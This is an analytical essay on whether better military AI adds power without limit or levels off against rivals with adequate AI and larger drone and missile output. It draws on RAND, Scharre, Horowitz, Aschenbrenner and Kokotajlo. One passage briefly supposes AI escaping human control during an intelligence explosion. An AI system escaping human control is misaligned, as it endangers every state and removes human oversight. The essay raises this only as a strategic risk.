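# Do military returns to better AI level off? Adequate AI plus mass against superior AI

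## What the question asks

Analysts disagree about how much a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is worth in war. For example, one state might have the best AI in the world, while its rival has AI that is some months older but factories that make many times as many drones, missiles and sensors. Would the better AI or the larger output decide a war between them? If the leader kept improving its AI, would the rival's factories eventually stop mattering?

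Armed forces have long argued over a version of this question. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the Washington defence research institute CSBA, describes a dispute between advocates of expensive, advanced weapons and advocates of cheaper, simpler ones. It treats several current American programmes for unmanned aircraft as bets on quantity. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, includes quantity versus quality among its four competitions. AI can help either side of the dispute, because it can make an advanced fighter more advanced and a cheap drone accurate. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls the combination of low cost and accuracy "precise mass".

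*Mass* here means the number of weapons, sensors and munitions that a side can field and replace. Replacement counts because in a long war a side fights mostly with what it builds after the start. *AI quality* means how capable a military's AI is. The two spread differently. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), discussing drones in Ukraine, points out that anyone can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) across the world, whereas drones need production, logistics, operators and maintenance.

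The word "uses" in the definition of AI quality also matters, because a country's laboratories may have a model that its army does not yet use. According to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. The article also reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires the adoption of frontier models, the most capable of the day, within 30 days of release. The AI gap between two militaries, often stated as months of lag, can therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between their countries' AI companies.

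### How AI adds military power

AI can add to military power through four channels: targeting, autonomy, planning and weapon design.

Targeting means finding things, identifying them and choosing which to strike. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, April 2026) describes central systems that analyse intelligence and quickly recommend targets for airstrikes. The bombs and aircraft stay the same, but fewer go to the wrong place or arrive after the target has left.

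Autonomy lets a weapon keep operating without a human at the controls. Officials told Frenkel and her colleagues that Russia is building versions of its Lancet drone that can pick their own targets. The Lancet circles over an area and then dives on a target. A drone that can recognise a vehicle with its own camera and processor still works when the enemy jams its radio link, which would make a drone that depends on the link useless. It also frees its operator to launch another.

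Planning means choosing what goes where, when and in what order, from a single raid up to the strategy of a war. In an air raid, for example, planners decide which aircraft will jam the radars, which will draw fire and which will strike. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues explored using AI to help with this kind of mission planning. They cautioned that changing the reward function, the score that the AI learns to maximise, can alter its behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, and that a simulation fast enough to learn in may not be accurate enough to trust.

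Weapon design means using AI as a researcher or engineer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) explains why this could matter even if the AI is a mediocre engineer. Ten thousand attempts at a hard scientific problem used to cost far too much, and AI may make them affordable. Suppose a human team has an even chance of designing a much cheaper interceptor missile, while each AI attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The AI still produces more successes per dollar on average if each attempt costs less than 1/500 as much as the team. Advantage would then depend more on computing power than on scarce experts.

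AI for targeting, autonomy and planning gets more out of the weapons a force already has, while AI for weapon design changes the weapons themselves. Much of the dispute depends on this difference. But a new design has to be manufactured before it affects a war, so the benefit of better design still depends partly on how many weapons a force can build.

### When AI is good enough

*Adequate AI* (or "good-enough" AI) is AI below the frontier that can do the military task at hand. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that rivals of the United States do not need to match its AI, only to have "sufficient" capability to exploit its forces' weak points. Their example is Ukraine, whose military runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on chips roughly a fourteenth as powerful as the Nvidia H200, a data-centre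 processor.

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that Russia also built its Lancet drone under sanctions, using smuggled Western parts, including small Nvidia computing modules, for autonomous targeting. By mid-2024 Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent. Because Russia was reporting on its own weapon in wartime, the figure is better evidence that it could field such a system than of how well the system worked. For some tasks, the AI model was no longer the obstacle by then. An engineer told Defense One (2024) that the models for tracking drones were "now good enough" and that the real difficulty was fitting them into larger systems.

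Whether a military's AI is adequate depends on its opponent as well as the task, and can change over time. A model that reliably recognises a tank in an open field may fail once the enemy uses decoys or new camouflage, and an enemy with better AI may find such tricks faster.

### Three claims about saturation

Saturation is the point beyond which better AI adds little military power to a given stock of weapons. People conflate three claims about saturation that have different consequences: that returns to AI quality have a hard ceiling, that they diminish but stay positive, and that a small lead is worth little against an opponent who also has good AI.

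A hard ceiling is a maximum performance that a given force cannot exceed, however much intelligence it has. The AI researcher François Chollet, in remarks reproduced by Asia Times, compares gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, any improvement is marginal. He adds that machines will have other advantages, such as speed. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, uses a military example in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots do not help much once the planes run out. He proposes asking in the same way which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high.

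Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give this idea an exact form, though for an economy and not for a war. Output $Y$ depends on physical input $P$ and intelligence $I$:

$$Y = \left[\alpha P^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of each input and $\rho$ sets how easily one can replace the other. If $\rho$ is below zero, the two are complements, and output approaches a finite limit as intelligence grows while the physical input stays fixed. With $\alpha = 1/2$, $\rho = -1$ and $P = 1$, raising $I$ from 1 to 9 lifts output from 1 to 1.8. Raising $I$ to 99 lifts output only to 1.98, and it never reaches 2. Doubling the physical input doubles this limit. If $\rho$ is $1/2$, so that intelligence can partly replace the physical input, the same increases in $I$ raise output from 1 to 4 and then to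 about 30, and output has no limit.

So the ceiling follows from an assumption about substitution. Kording and Marinescu take their baseline value from estimates of how labour and capital replace each other in manufacturing. Those estimates are a sensible starting point for modelling an economy, but they provide little evidence about whether running a campaign more intelligently can replace a thousand missiles.

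Saying that returns diminish but stay positive is a weaker claim than saying that they level off. If a force starts with a strength of 100 and successive generations of AI add 40, 20, 10, 5 and so on, halving each time, its strength never passes 180. If the generations instead add 40, 20, about 13, 10, 8 and so on, each gain being 40 divided by the number of the generation, the gains still shrink but their sum has no limit. The two curves are identical through the second generation, so someone who had seen only those two generations could not tell which curve the force was on.

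The lack of a ceiling may also matter little in practice. On the second curve, the force needs 83 generations of AI to reach a strength of 300. If strength rises in proportion to numbers, a rival that triples its arsenal reaches the same strength without better AI. But AI quality has no agreed unit, and strength that rises slowly per generation can still rise quickly per year if new generations come fast enough.

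The claim about a small lead is about the gap between two sides, not the level either has reached, so it can hold even if returns never diminish. Suppose every step in AI quality multiplies a force's strength by 1.05, so each step adds more than the one before. A side at level 30 has a 5 per cent edge over an opponent at level 29. The opponent can cancel it with 5 per cent more weapons, or with about half that under the square law, a combat model in which strength grows with the square of numbers. Against an opponent at level 15, the same side has an advantage of a little over two to one.

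Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same levels, 30 and 15, to make this argument about dominance. They suggest that very advanced AI might well let its owner dominate a state with today's AI but not a state only slightly behind.

Evidence for one of these claims may therefore not support another. For example, a stalemate between two armies with similar AI fits a hard ceiling, but it equally fits a world in which a large lead would be decisive. The best strategy for each side also depends on which claim is true. Under a hard ceiling, the state with the larger factories can let its AI fall far behind, as long as it stays above the saturation point. If small leads are worth little but large ones are decisive, that state has to keep the gap small.

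### What it means to prevail

To "prevail" can mean to win the war, to deny the other side victory, or to escape domination. A state wins when it achieves what it fought for, such as capturing territory or bringing down a government. It denies victory when it stops its enemy from achieving those aims, even if it suffers terrible losses and gains nothing itself. It escapes domination when it can still refuse the stronger state's orders, which means it keeps its own government, forces and, if it wants one, AI programme.

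Mass can be enough for denial even where it would not be enough for victory. Imagine a fleet that has to cross a strait to land an army, and a defender with 10,000 cheap attack drones, 100 of which must get through to stop the landing. If the fleet's AI-directed defences destroy 90 per cent of the drones, 1,000 get through. At 99 per cent, exactly 100 do, and the landing still fails, even though the defender might be unable to mount an invasion itself. At 99.9 per cent, only ten get through and the fleet lands its army, so denial by mass works only while the attacker's defences stay below some level. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that cheap drones in large quantities could help the United States "deter or defeat" a major power with larger forces. Those are different standards, because deterrence needs only the prospect of failure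 or of unbearable losses.

Escaping domination can require even less. A state might lose its navy and an island but stay independent because the winner dares not press further. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry, notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction, since the dominant side may need to be safe from every existing or future attack. To dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons or thousands of dispersed missiles, the leader would have to disarm it or block nearly everything it fired. Mass helps the weaker side if enough of it survives a first strike, so a large arsenal in a few known depots would not be enough.

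### Control over other states

The strongest outcome under discussion is a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. The EA Forum entry notes that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Whether an AI lead amounts to such an advantage therefore depends on what everyone else has, including their hardware.

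Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, commented on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He wrote that war requires large investments in personnel and equipment, so AI looked better suited to productive work than to fighting, although a very fast and surprising jump in capability could still be decisive. He had in mind a company or a small project. His objection is somewhat weaker for a great power that leads in AI, because it already has an army.

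The answer matters because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could give orders to all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field) could easily neutralise its opponents' defences and stop every other AI programme by force or threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the paper cites, thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI speeds up its own development, since a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The paper contrasts the dominance doctrine with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor weapons that prevail over all others.

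Governments may act on their beliefs about the military returns to better AI long before anyone knows whether those returns level off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if a government expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, it has a reason to attack a rival before the rival gains one. A government that doesn't expect this will find losing the race much less frightening, because the losers could hold out and might eventually catch up.

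### The two positions

The *saturation case* is the view that military returns to better AI level off at a point that a capable rival can reach with AI well short of the frontier. On this view, once both sides reach that point, the side that can field and replace more weapons wins, or at least cannot be defeated.

The *compounding case* is the view that military power keeps growing as AI improves well past the adequate level, because superhuman AI can design better weapons and strategies. On this view, a large enough lead in AI outweighs any disadvantage in numbers and could give one state a decisive strategic advantage.

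## The case that adequate AI plus mass prevails

The argument that returns level off starts with the claim that better AI can improve performance on many military tasks only up to a limit. Near that limit, shortages of weapons, information or supplies constrain a force more than the quality of its AI does. AI well below the frontier is enough to make cheap weapons accurate, which gives the advantage to the side that builds more of them.

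Few analysts defend every step of this argument. Most argue for one or two steps, and some of them, including Horowitz, leave open whether much better AI would transform war.

### Where better AI stops helping

Small drones attacking vehicles cannot hit more than 100 per cent of the time, and ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Horowitz and Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, gives some idea of how close current systems come. Ukrainian operators told Joshi that a highly trained pilot in an elite unit hits with up to 70 or 75 per cent of drones, and an average pilot with perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. Companies are building software that steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, and in some cases the last two kilometres, so that jamming near the target no longer matters. Joshi says that pilots using this software hit more than 80 per cent of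 the time after about half an hour of training.

For an average pilot, then, the software raises hits per thousand drones from at most 200 to at least 800. Perfect software could add at most 200 more. A rival whose drones still hit 80 per cent of the time could match that by launching 1,250 drones for every 1,000 the better side launches.

Joshi, a journalist, based his figures on what users and manufacturers told him, not on a controlled trial, and they describe drones flying against the defences of the time. If new decoys lower the hit rate again, better guidance will again have much room to raise it, so the limit on a hit rate does not by itself limit the value of better AI.

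Other tasks are limited by a shortage of information. Burdette and six co-authors at RAND asked what happens to warfare when AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. They think armies will keep "mission command", in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, rather than have a brilliant AI general direct everything from headquarters or let autonomous swarms decide everything for themselves. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI makes both more capable without removing that difference.

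Physics also limits how well drones can coordinate. Radio waves hardly penetrate water, so underwater drones have trouble communicating. In the air, drones that exchange messages emit signals that an enemy can jam or hack. Horowitz thinks armies under heavy jamming may therefore prefer many drones that each find their own way to the target over a true swarm, even if the software for a swarm exists.

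Forces also run out of ammunition. Joshi cites a 2023 warning in the British Army Review that an enemy might bring up more waves of troops than Britain has sensors and long-range weapons to deal with. An AI system that finds every one of those troops is of little use once the ammunition is gone. Horowitz, who worked on this problem as a Pentagon official, says that factories can make only so many advanced American missiles and that the government can raise that limit only slowly. That was one reason the Pentagon turned to cheaper autonomous systems.

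### Precise mass

Horowitz's argument for precise mass begins with a change in prices. For about forty years, he says, militaries paid more and more for each accurate weapon. Now advances in AI and manufacturing, and the spread of basic guidance technology, let almost anyone strike precisely at lower cost. He divides a weapon into a truck (the delivery vehicle), a brain (the software) and a payload. He concludes from the war in Ukraine that the brain sometimes matters much more than the truck. That need not favor the side with the best AI, because a good enough brain can go into a very cheap truck and copying software costs almost nothing.

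The Shahed-136 is an Iranian attack drone that can fly more than a thousand kilometres. It is much less sophisticated than an American cruise missile costing about $3 million, and an air-defence crew has a good chance of stopping any single drone. Horowitz points out that no single drone has to get through, because its users fire many at once, which wears down the defences and gives better missiles behind them an easier path. He and Joshi call this combination a high-low mix, and Horowitz describes cheap and expensive weapons as complements at this stage more than substitutes. He argues that a force with only high-quality weapons would be betting that the war will be short.

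Gupta and Reddie argue that the AI that matters most in war is built for single tasks, such as recognising targets, combining data from several sensors, or assessing the damage after a strike. One of their examples is *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin intended to train a model to pick out the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a model needs good pictures of destroyers, but it doesn't need to be able to write code or hold a conversation.

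Gupta and Reddie also argue that a small model that makes a cheap drone deadlier can have more strategic impact than a far more powerful general-purpose model used for benign purposes. But the case for compounding returns concerns powerful models used to plan campaigns or design weapons, and they do not compare the small model with those. Their main target is American export policy, which treats the computing power behind a model as a measure of its danger. They count AI that can design new pathogens or find unknown flaws in software as weaponised, so they do not hold that only small models matter in war.

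Adequate AI is easier to build for some battlefields than for others. Joshi observes that on parts of the front in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, anything that moves is a Russian military vehicle, and that during an invasion of Taiwan nearly every ship in the strait would be a target. In a city, the AI would have to tell a soldier from a civilian in a stairwell. Horowitz agrees that cities are the last place where autonomous weapons would work. A military that expects to fight in Taipei therefore has more to gain from better AI than one that expects to fight in the Taiwan Strait.

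### Why accuracy rewards numbers

Once cheap weapons can hit their targets, they are more than a nuisance and can ruin an opponent who depends on expensive ones. Gupta and Reddie express this as an exchange ratio, the monetary value of enemy losses divided by that of one's own. When a system costing thousands of dollars reliably destroys one costing millions, the loss of a single tank or radar matters less than the gradual loss of a force that its owner can't afford to replace. They consider the United States especially exposed because so much of its strength is in aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and missile defences.

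In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), defence analyst Paul Scharre compares the prices of interceptors and drones. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. A Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates. If one Patriot stops one Shahed, the defender spends over 100 times as much as the attacker at the higher drone price and almost 600 times as much at the lower one. Scharre's main example is the 2026 war with Iran, which badly depleted American stocks of interceptors.

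The ratio is specific to Patriots, though. Scharre also describes Merops, an interceptor drone that costs around $15,000. If the defender uses one per Shahed, it spends less than half the price of a $35,000 Shahed, or about twice the price of a $7,000 one. He proposes building cheap interceptors in large numbers, so attackers and defenders would both be competing in mass. But a side with better AI for weapon design might develop a still cheaper interceptor sooner.

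The RAND paper gives another reason to expect numbers to win. In the past, a side that relied on mass usually had to spend more in total than an opponent that relied on quality. Autonomous aircraft could reverse this, because they need no pilot training, ejection seat or life support, and can sit in storage for years like missiles. The larger force might then also cost less. In the paper's illustrative calculation, 950 simple drones beat 300 much deadlier autonomous fighters.

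Their overall advice goes beyond a preference for numbers. As quoted by Burdette's former programme at MIT, the report recommends that the American military use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Deception here includes software that runs fleets of decoys, times troop movements to gaps in satellite coverage and generates false radio traffic, and better AI could plausibly do all this better. Cyber resilience also depends partly on AI quality, since they hope that AI tools will remove flaws from software before deployment. Their assessment, which they call preliminary, supports the view that AI favours quantity over quality in weapons, but it doesn't show that the quality of the AI itself stops mattering.

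Wealth alone does not give a country mass. By Scharre's figures, Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, although the American economy is 140 times as large. The technology in small military drones comes from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. The Pentagon does not want to depend on Chinese hardware, so it buys much more expensive American drones. The United States plans to have 340,000 drones delivered by 2027, and the army's target is at least a million by 2028. But Scharre notes that the United States hardly has an industry yet that can make small drones on that scale.

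### Adoption and small leads

The saturation case also requires the rival to have adequate AI. Scharre thinks every military will have it. He describes the United States and China as essentially at parity, with Chinese models only months behind, partly because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Earlier American leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons lasted much longer. He therefore thinks it matters less which country develops an AI capability first than which military puts it to use first.

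Scharre's historical example is naval aviation between the world wars. Britain was the first to develop aircraft carriers and had some of the most advanced aircraft technology, but Japan and the United States overtook it after it gave responsibility for naval aviation to the Royal Air Force instead of the navy. Scharre also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars between 1956 and 1992 and found that opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Scharre reasons that if opponents usually have similar technology, their methods make the difference.

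Biddle's finding supports that conclusion for wars between near-equals. But wars with small technology gaps provide little evidence about large gaps, and three years may be a much larger gap in AI than it was in tanks.

Other writers share the emphasis on adoption. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI through society, and criticises those who see it as a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every mental task. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* attributes the American problem to institutions, not technology. RAND's study of the four competitions predicts that the advantage will go to the side that best manages the transition, which may not be the side with the best algorithm. Horowitz recalls from his time at the Pentagon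 that his department needed more than 40 briefings to Congress to move less than a billion dollars, about 0.05 per cent of the defence budget, to pay for the first few thousand drones of a programme called Replicator. Scharre reports that Replicator then produced hundreds of systems, short of its goal of thousands.

All this is good evidence that a lead in the laboratory may not reach the battlefield. It is weaker evidence for saturation, which concerns the AI that a military actually uses. If the state with the best AI also adopted it fastest, the argument from adoption would give its rival no reason for confidence.

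Scharre himself expects better AI to keep changing war. He foresees swarms of thousands of drones that react with a speed and coordination no human pilots could match. He also wants the United States to stretch its lead from about three months to 18, partly by holding back the release of some models, which would make little sense if an extra year of AI progress were worthless. He compares computing power today to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If two militaries have the same model, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of it to search satellite images or plan strikes. Computing power is in this respect a kind of mass. A rival with more drone factories may have fewer chips, in which case neither side has the advantage in both kinds of mass.

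Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against people who urge a race to AGI. They write that such people seem to assume that, at some level, AI lets its owner dominate everyone with weaker AI, including those just one level below. They doubt that a one-level lead would bring dominance, even if a fifteen-level lead might. If progress is more continuous than that assumption implies, a rival can be slightly behind without being dominated. But a rival whose AI merely stays good enough for today's tasks might fall further behind than that.

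Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also connect the saturation case to work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023) on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses throughout the economy. They report that Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, and add that "on this view" military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. The claim about numbers does not follow from the claim about speed, because a technology can take decades to change armies and still end up changing them completely. So Ding and Dafoe's historical argument, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report it, supports doubts about a sudden takeover, but not the idea that better AI eventually adds little.

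### If one side's AI is far superhuman

Most of these arguments concern opponents with roughly comparable AI. Scharre's argument relies on a gap of months between the two sides, and Gupta and Reddie draw on small models that armies can already run. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND authors treat the quality advantage of Germany's first jet fighter in 1945 as probably about the most any side can achieve against a sophisticated peer. But people designed that aircraft, and a state with far superhuman engineering might not have a peer.

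The RAND paper has an answer that applies at any level of intelligence. Even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, and an opponent with cheap decoys can keep it short of reliable information. It also cannot destroy more than a thousand targets with a thousand single-use drones if each can destroy only one. This is a strong reply as long as the weapons stay the same.

Horowitz concedes that new weapons could remove some of these limits. If AGI were like having 10,000 Einsteins who never tire, he says, it would lead to many breakthroughs. He mentions materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, batteries that make energy weapons practical, and sensors that find submarines. He also names underwater communication, one of the physical limits on drones today, as a problem that one might use AGI to solve. But he says nobody can know in advance which breakthroughs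 will come or when. He also says it is unclear whether the security returns rise in a straight line with the quality of a country's AI, so those who cite him for precise mass should not treat the question as settled in favour of saturation.

A better defence of the saturation case is that new weapons may take years to build even if AI improves quickly. Joshi reports that the Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspects that militaries underestimate how fast AI will improve, but he thinks they may be right about how long it takes to design and produce an aircraft with today's procedures and factories. During such a delay, the leader in AI would still have to fight with its existing weapons, and a rival with more weapons could hold out. But Horowitz allows that AI may also improve what countries manufacture and how, which could shorten the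 delay.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways a rival could use the delay to close the gap. It could distil the leader's models. It could also steal them, because AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. If the rival still expected to fall hopelessly behind, it could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The leader would have to maintain a far superhuman lead through all of this for long enough to build a stock of weapons.

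The obvious objection is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader passes through many levels of capability before anyone can respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this rapid progress would raise the risk that humans lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to count on dominating others, but it barely supports the claim that mass prevails, because an AI that had escaped human control could be as dangerous to the country with more drones as to the country that built it.

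The best answer for those who think adequate AI plus mass prevails is therefore that a leader with superhuman AI needs time to turn it into superior hardware, and a well-armed rival can use that time to copy the AI or attack it. In giving this answer, they give up the claim that there is a ceiling on what intelligence can add. The answer would fail against a leader that could protect its models and data centres and build its new weapons quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI may help developers defend against cyberattacks, and they call none of their considerations conclusive.

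## The case that better AI keeps adding military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a well-armed rival, as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. They might produce hacking tools that cripple much of an enemy's force, new weapons of mass destruction and impenetrable missile defences. Robot factories would make the new weapons in enormous numbers. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow progress, but he argues that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive advantage.

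Amodei, whose example of planes and pilots illustrates how intelligence can run into limits, also writes of "the enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In that passage, he worries that some group could use AI to seize power suddenly, including within its own country.

The compounding case combines several claims, and each could be true without the others:

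- Gains in sensing, speed, accuracy and survival multiply one another.
- Research by very many AI systems produces decades' worth of new weapons in a few years.
- Some of these weapons make an enemy's existing stock useless.
- Better strategy lets the leader choose when and where to fight.
- AI can build factories as well as design weapons, so a rival's advantage in mass is temporary.

### Gains that multiply

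To destroy a target, a force has to find it, act before it moves, get a weapon past the defences and hit it. If each step succeeds half the time, one attempt in 16 destroys its target. Raising one step to 90 per cent increases the number of targets destroyed by 80 per cent. Raising all four to 90 per cent increases it more than tenfold. A military can therefore get far ahead through modest improvements in many places, which is how Aschenbrenner explains the coalition's lead in the 1991 Gulf War.

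This doesn't remove the ceiling that the saturation case relies on. Once each of the four steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, perfect AI could increase the number of successes by only about 50 per cent, and a rival could match that with about 50 per cent more weapons.

The gains from better survival have no such ceiling. If an enemy shoots down an aircraft on one flight in ten, the aircraft makes ten flights on average. At one in 100 it makes 100, and at one in 1,000 it makes 1,000, as long as the war lasts long enough and the ground crews can keep up. This helps only a force with reusable weapons, because a single-use drone makes one flight however well its AI can dodge.

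None of these gains requires superhuman AI. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that large forces need AI because no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day or react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones. He concludes that "AI strongly favors major powers", and calls it an illusion that drone warfare inherently favours smaller countries. But he also counts drone-manufacturing capacity, training data and organisation as determinants of military power, and names China as the most obvious beneficiary, partly because it dominates drone manufacturing. Ferguson gives good reasons why a large force needs capable AI, but much less reason to think that a small force with better AI could beat it.

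### Decades of research in a few years

Better AI could keep adding military power by speeding up the research that improves weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three authors at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes defence planning as depending on the pace of both weapons programmes and science. Planners have to guess what science will offer an enemy during a weapon's life, and some American weapons now in development are expected to serve until late in this century. If AI speeds up science but not procurement, a weapon could be obsolete before it enters service. The first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

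Slow procurement usually supports the saturation case because it delays the leader's new weapons, but it also stops a rival from adapting its old ones. The leader gains most if it can deploy its new weapon quickly, as with software, while the rival needs new ships or missiles to counter it.

The Los Alamos paper argues that AI will probably be most useful where researchers can easily check a solution. Its examples include shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast), the mathematics of codebreaking and the detection of undersea vehicles. Failed attempts do little harm in this work, so the AI's speed and low cost matter more than its brilliance.

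Many weapons need slower tests. If an AI proposes 1,000 missile engines and each needs a week on one of ten test stands, testing them all takes nearly two years. A better AI could pick out the ten most promising designs, which would take only a week to test. Slow testing therefore makes having more AI researchers less useful and good judgement more valuable. It is uncertain how far judgement can replace tests. Amodei expects AI simulation or analysis to replace many slow and expensive experiments, though his example is clinical trials of drugs, not weapons. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to transform industry, but in *The Industrial Explosion* they allow that some technologies might not speed up until robots have built more physical infrastructure for experiments.

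If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is Aschenbrenner's estimate of the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years, and Biddle found that opponents in land wars were nearly that far apart on average. A six-month lead would equal 20 years only if progress were 40 times as fast as normal.

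Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of "mere months" would be enough only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. His claim about a longer lead depends mainly on rapid progress, while his claim about the shorter one also depends on superhuman AI. Both comparisons with the 1991 Gulf War treat a lead in research as a lead in equipment, but the coalition already had its weapons and crews who knew how to use them.

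### Whether a lead lasts

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden explosion in AI progress. He assumed a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough to dominate everyone else since the Industrial Revolution, so at the faster pace a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and he thought one AI project could keep its secrets for a few years more easily than a whole industrial economy could for decades.

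He later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year, and the leader is three years ahead because it has 300 discoveries that nobody else has. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the others can make 300 discoveries in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 discoveries that nobody else has.

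Whether the leader can get them depends on how much of its progress comes from its own work. Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating up a ramp. If one starts three seconds ahead, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds becomes much shorter.

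According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine expect a leader to escape this problem once AI does most AI research, because the leader's own systems would then supply most of its progress and each improvement would speed up the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also mentions that a small initial lead may compound into a much larger one. But in Kokotajlo's model without sharing, the gap in capability widens while the gap in time stays the same, so a rival six months behind still reaches every level six months later. To dominate that rival, the leader would have to act within those six months or slow it down.

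Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage is possible. He guesses that one company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. He and Paul Christiano disagree less about great powers than about companies. Christiano doubted that a small AI project could defeat a state, but Kokotajlo quotes him as agreeing that a major power might pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily". Christiano expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerates.

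### Weapons that make old stocks useless

Some new weapons might stop a rival from using most of its arsenal. Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* summarises a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that lists advanced drone swarms, new forms of electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that disables electronics) and decisive cyber weapons. Amadori and colleagues add "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy.

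Cyber weapons show most clearly how numbers could stop mattering. If each interceptor stops one drone, an attacker with ten times as many drones forces the defender to use ten times as many interceptors. But if 100,000 drones run the same software, the defender might be able to exploit a single flaw to disable all of them with little more effort than disabling one. Precise mass could create this weakness because it depends on running copies of cheap software on large numbers of cheap vehicles.

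The rival can protect itself by using several kinds of software, keeping drones off networks and repairing flaws as it finds them. An autonomous drone that receives no signals after launch is also hard to hack in flight. The Los Alamos paper nevertheless expresses doubt that a military could credibly modify its current strategic systems against every weakness that AI might find. It recommends preparing a wide variety of weapons that do not all fail in the same way, which a rival with large factories could also do.

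Amodei cites the cybersecurity effects of Claude Mythos Preview, his own company's model, as proof that AI now has strategic consequences. But disabling an army takes much more than finding flaws in software. In November 2025 the Los Alamos researchers knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they noted that a state would keep such a breakthrough secret.

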